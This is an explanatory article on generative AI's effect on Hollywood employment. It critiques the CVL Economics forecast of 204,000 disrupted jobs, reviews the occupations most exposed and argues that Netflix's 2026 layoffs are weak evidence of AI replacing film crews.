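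AI may reduce location filming first in advertising. Shoot days for commercials in Los Angeles fell by 15.9% in the third quarter of 2026, while those for feature films rose by 2.1%. A July AFP report in The Standard cites recent ad campaigns as an example of how convincing AI video has become. Commercials are also short, so a video model has fewer chances to make a mistake. But they don't qualify for California's tax credit, so advertisers may instead be filming in cheaper places.

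### The forecast of 204,000 affected jobs

The best-known forecast of AI's effect on Hollywood jobs is *Future Unscripted* (2024), by the consulting firm CVL Economics. The firm surveyed 300 executives and managers in November and December 2023 and estimated that AI would disrupt 203,800 US entertainment jobs by 2026.

Only 120 of the 300 respondents worked in film, television and animation. The rest came from music, games, publishing, broadcasting and online media. CVL Economics asked them which job titles they expected AI to consolidate or replace over the next three years, and what percentage of jobs this would affect. It turned the answers into a score for each industry and combined the scores with employment data. For film, television and animation, it estimated that 118,500 jobs would be affected, or 21.4% of the 555,000 it counted.

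CVL Economics counted a job as "disrupted" if AI would consolidate, replace or eliminate a significant number of its tasks (*Los Angeles Times*, 2024). It says in its conclusion that the total "doesn't necessarily translate to 204,000 job losses", but elsewhere it calls the same jobs "displaced", which encouraged readers to assume they would be lost.

The Animation Guild, the Concept Art Association, the Human Artistry Campaign and the National Cartoonists Society Foundation commissioned the study. All four represent or support artists and had an interest in showing that AI threatened jobs. But the answers came from managers, who had different interests. Some may have exaggerated what AI would do because they wanted to seem up to date.

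Three-quarters of the survey's respondents said AI had already supported cutting or combining jobs in their division, which is hard to believe because only a quarter of the businesses had an AI programme. Some employees may have been using ChatGPT on their own, but the gap suggests that many respondents answered imprecisely.

The estimate also covers only people on a payroll, although about 29% of workers in arts, design, entertainment and media are self-employed or have similar arrangements, compared with about 7% across all occupations. It doesn't count any new jobs that AI might create, either. These omissions could skew the estimate in opposite directions.

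The three years are now almost over. The managers were right that AI would become more important, as Netflix's roughly 300 titles show. The jobs estimate is much harder to check. Production employment fell by 19% between December 2023 and February 2026. The similarity to the forecast of 21.4% is probably a coincidence, because the forecast covered a much larger group of workers and concerned changes to their tasks, and the fall had several causes besides AI. Checking the estimate properly would mean asking the same companies how many jobs they had combined or cut because of AI.

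### The most exposed occupations

Monthly payroll figures for film production combine compositors, carpenters and accountants, so they can't show which occupation AI has hurt most. The Washington Times, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that behind-the-camera workers logged 36% fewer hours than in 2022, but that figure also covers many occupations. The evidence about particular jobs comes mainly from what the tools can do and what managers expect.

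**Visual effects artists** are exposed to AI because it can already do some of their routine work, such as removing wires. In the survey, 44% of respondents in film, television and animation expected AI to affect 3D modelling, and 37% expected it to affect compositing (combining separate images into one shot). Ben Affleck said on CNBC in 2024 that he "wouldn't like to be in the visual effects business," in remarks quoted by The A.V. Club's *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means*. He added that "maybe it shouldn't take a thousand people to render something." Affleck owned an AI company at the time, which most viewers wouldn't have known.

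Artists still have to correct the software's mistakes, and if effects become cheaper, directors may ask for more effects. Beginners are probably worse off than experienced artists, because tracing actors and cleaning up footage are common first jobs in effects. CVL Economics expects entry-level jobs to be the most affected across entertainment. If so, studios could run short of experienced artists in ten years because they trained too few beginners.

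**Concept artists** may be more exposed than managers expected. Only about 15% of the film and television respondents named storyboard artists and illustrators as vulnerable. Yet Martin Scorsese, A24 and several Netflix productions have all since used AI for storyboards or early designs. People Matters, a human resources trade publication, also lists storyboarding among the tasks that AI is replacing. When a designer generates these pictures instead of hiring a freelance artist, no one is dismissed, so payroll surveys don't record the lost work.

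**Extras** have contractual protection for only a limited number of places in each scene. AI can fill the rest, much as it filled out the crowds on *Moses*, and InterPositive forecast a 70% saving on background actors and stand-ins in its patent application. A generated crowd doesn't always replace paid extras, since a small production might never have been able to afford them.

**Set builders** can keep their jobs but get fewer days of work. A carpenter who spends two days building cardboard columns like those on *Moses*, instead of three weeks building a carved hall, still appears in the credits but earns much less.

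**Dubbing actors** seem particularly vulnerable. In the survey, 44% of all respondents thought AI would produce convincing foreign-language dubbing within three years, and some software can already adjust an actor's lips to match the new words. SAG-AFTRA's new consent rule for dubbing protects only the original actor. If a Hollywood star agrees to an AI-generated French version, the French actor who would have voiced the role has no say under that contract.

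Studios expect some other jobs to grow. In the survey, 94% of respondents thought AI would lead to new roles in their organizations. Erwin's AI artists are an early example. But the AI jobs that studios advertised in June were few and specialized, so they don't help most carpenters or make-up artists.

Work on short programmes for the internet has also increased. Online content accounted for 556 shoot days in Los Angeles in the third quarter, up 16.3% from a year earlier. These productions are usually smaller than television dramas, so they employ fewer people per shoot day.

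### Netflix's layoffs

On 14 October 2026 Netflix announced that it would cut nearly 1,000 jobs, about 6% of its workforce, in its biggest round of cuts in years. There is little evidence that the company's enthusiasm for AI led to the cuts.

Netflix's layoffs of 6% of its workforce in 2026 fell mainly on its product, technology, legal and human resources teams, not on film crews, whom productions usually hire for one project at a time. In a memo to staff, the co-chief executives, Ted Sarandos and Greg Peters, said business was strong but that Netflix had to be "disciplined about where we prioritize our people and resources". ABC News' *Netflix is laying off 6% of its workforce* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report, doesn't mention AI as a reason, and Netflix declined to comment beyond the memo.

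Slower growth is a more obvious explanation for Netflix's job cuts. Its revenue rose by 11.8% in the third quarter, its weakest growth in three years, according to Stout's *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results*. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that average viewing per member has fallen from 66 hours a month in early 2023 to about 49. Slashdot's *Netflix Cuts About 6% of Jobs In Biggest Layoffs Since 2022* (2026) notes that Netflix is also under pressure from YouTube and TikTok. Its quarterly profit still rose by 44% from the year before.

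AI may still have contributed to these layoffs, though that is speculation. Programmers and lawyers can do some of their work faster with AI, and Netflix had good reason not to mention this while its use of AI was annoying actors and crews. But the layoffs shouldn't count as evidence that AI is replacing film workers. Even if AI caused all of them, they would mostly show how it affects office jobs at a technology company.

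### Fewer big location shoots, or the same films made differently

Matt Damon doubts that studios will keep paying for shoots like that of *The Odyssey*, while Jon Erwin says actors and directors remain at the centre of his productions. Both could be right, because they are mostly talking about different people. A studio could keep the star and the director but stop sending the crew on location.

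Erwin also thinks AI can save jobs in Hollywood, and it could do so even while reducing the total amount of work. Suppose a film shot abroad employs 300 people for ten weeks, 50 of them from Los Angeles. That is 3,000 weeks of work, including 500 for people from Los Angeles. If a stage in Los Angeles can produce a similar film with 100 local people in six weeks, the city gets 600 weeks of work instead of 500, but the total falls by 80%, and the loss falls on crews abroad.

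In this invented example, the studio would have to make five films on the stage to employ as many people as the original shoot did. Albert Cheng of Amazon MGM Studios has given a figure of five films for the price of one, which would be just enough if all five were made. With so many viewers watching less, the studio might prefer to make two and keep the rest of the money.

Researchers could better measure AI's effect on jobs if they knew how many hours each occupation worked on each production, along with the budget, the filming locations and how much AI the production used. Payroll companies should have much of this information already. Researchers could then compare productions of similar size and type from before and after AI became common. Counting location shoots would be less useful, because studios may cancel them for many reasons.

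If the slump has nothing to do with AI, hours should fall at a similar rate in most occupations, mainly because studios are making fewer films. If AI is replacing people, hours per film should fall most for compositors, extras and set builders, and less for jobs that AI can't easily do, such as hairdressing. Damon's prediction would need a separate test, preferably a count of how many less famous directors can still get money for location shoots, since Christopher Nolan probably can for as long as he wants to make them.

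Netflix knows which of its titles used AI. It could answer much of the question about jobs by publishing the crew hours for those titles beside the hours for similar ones that didn't use it. The figures it has published so far, on titles and costs, don't show how many people did the work.
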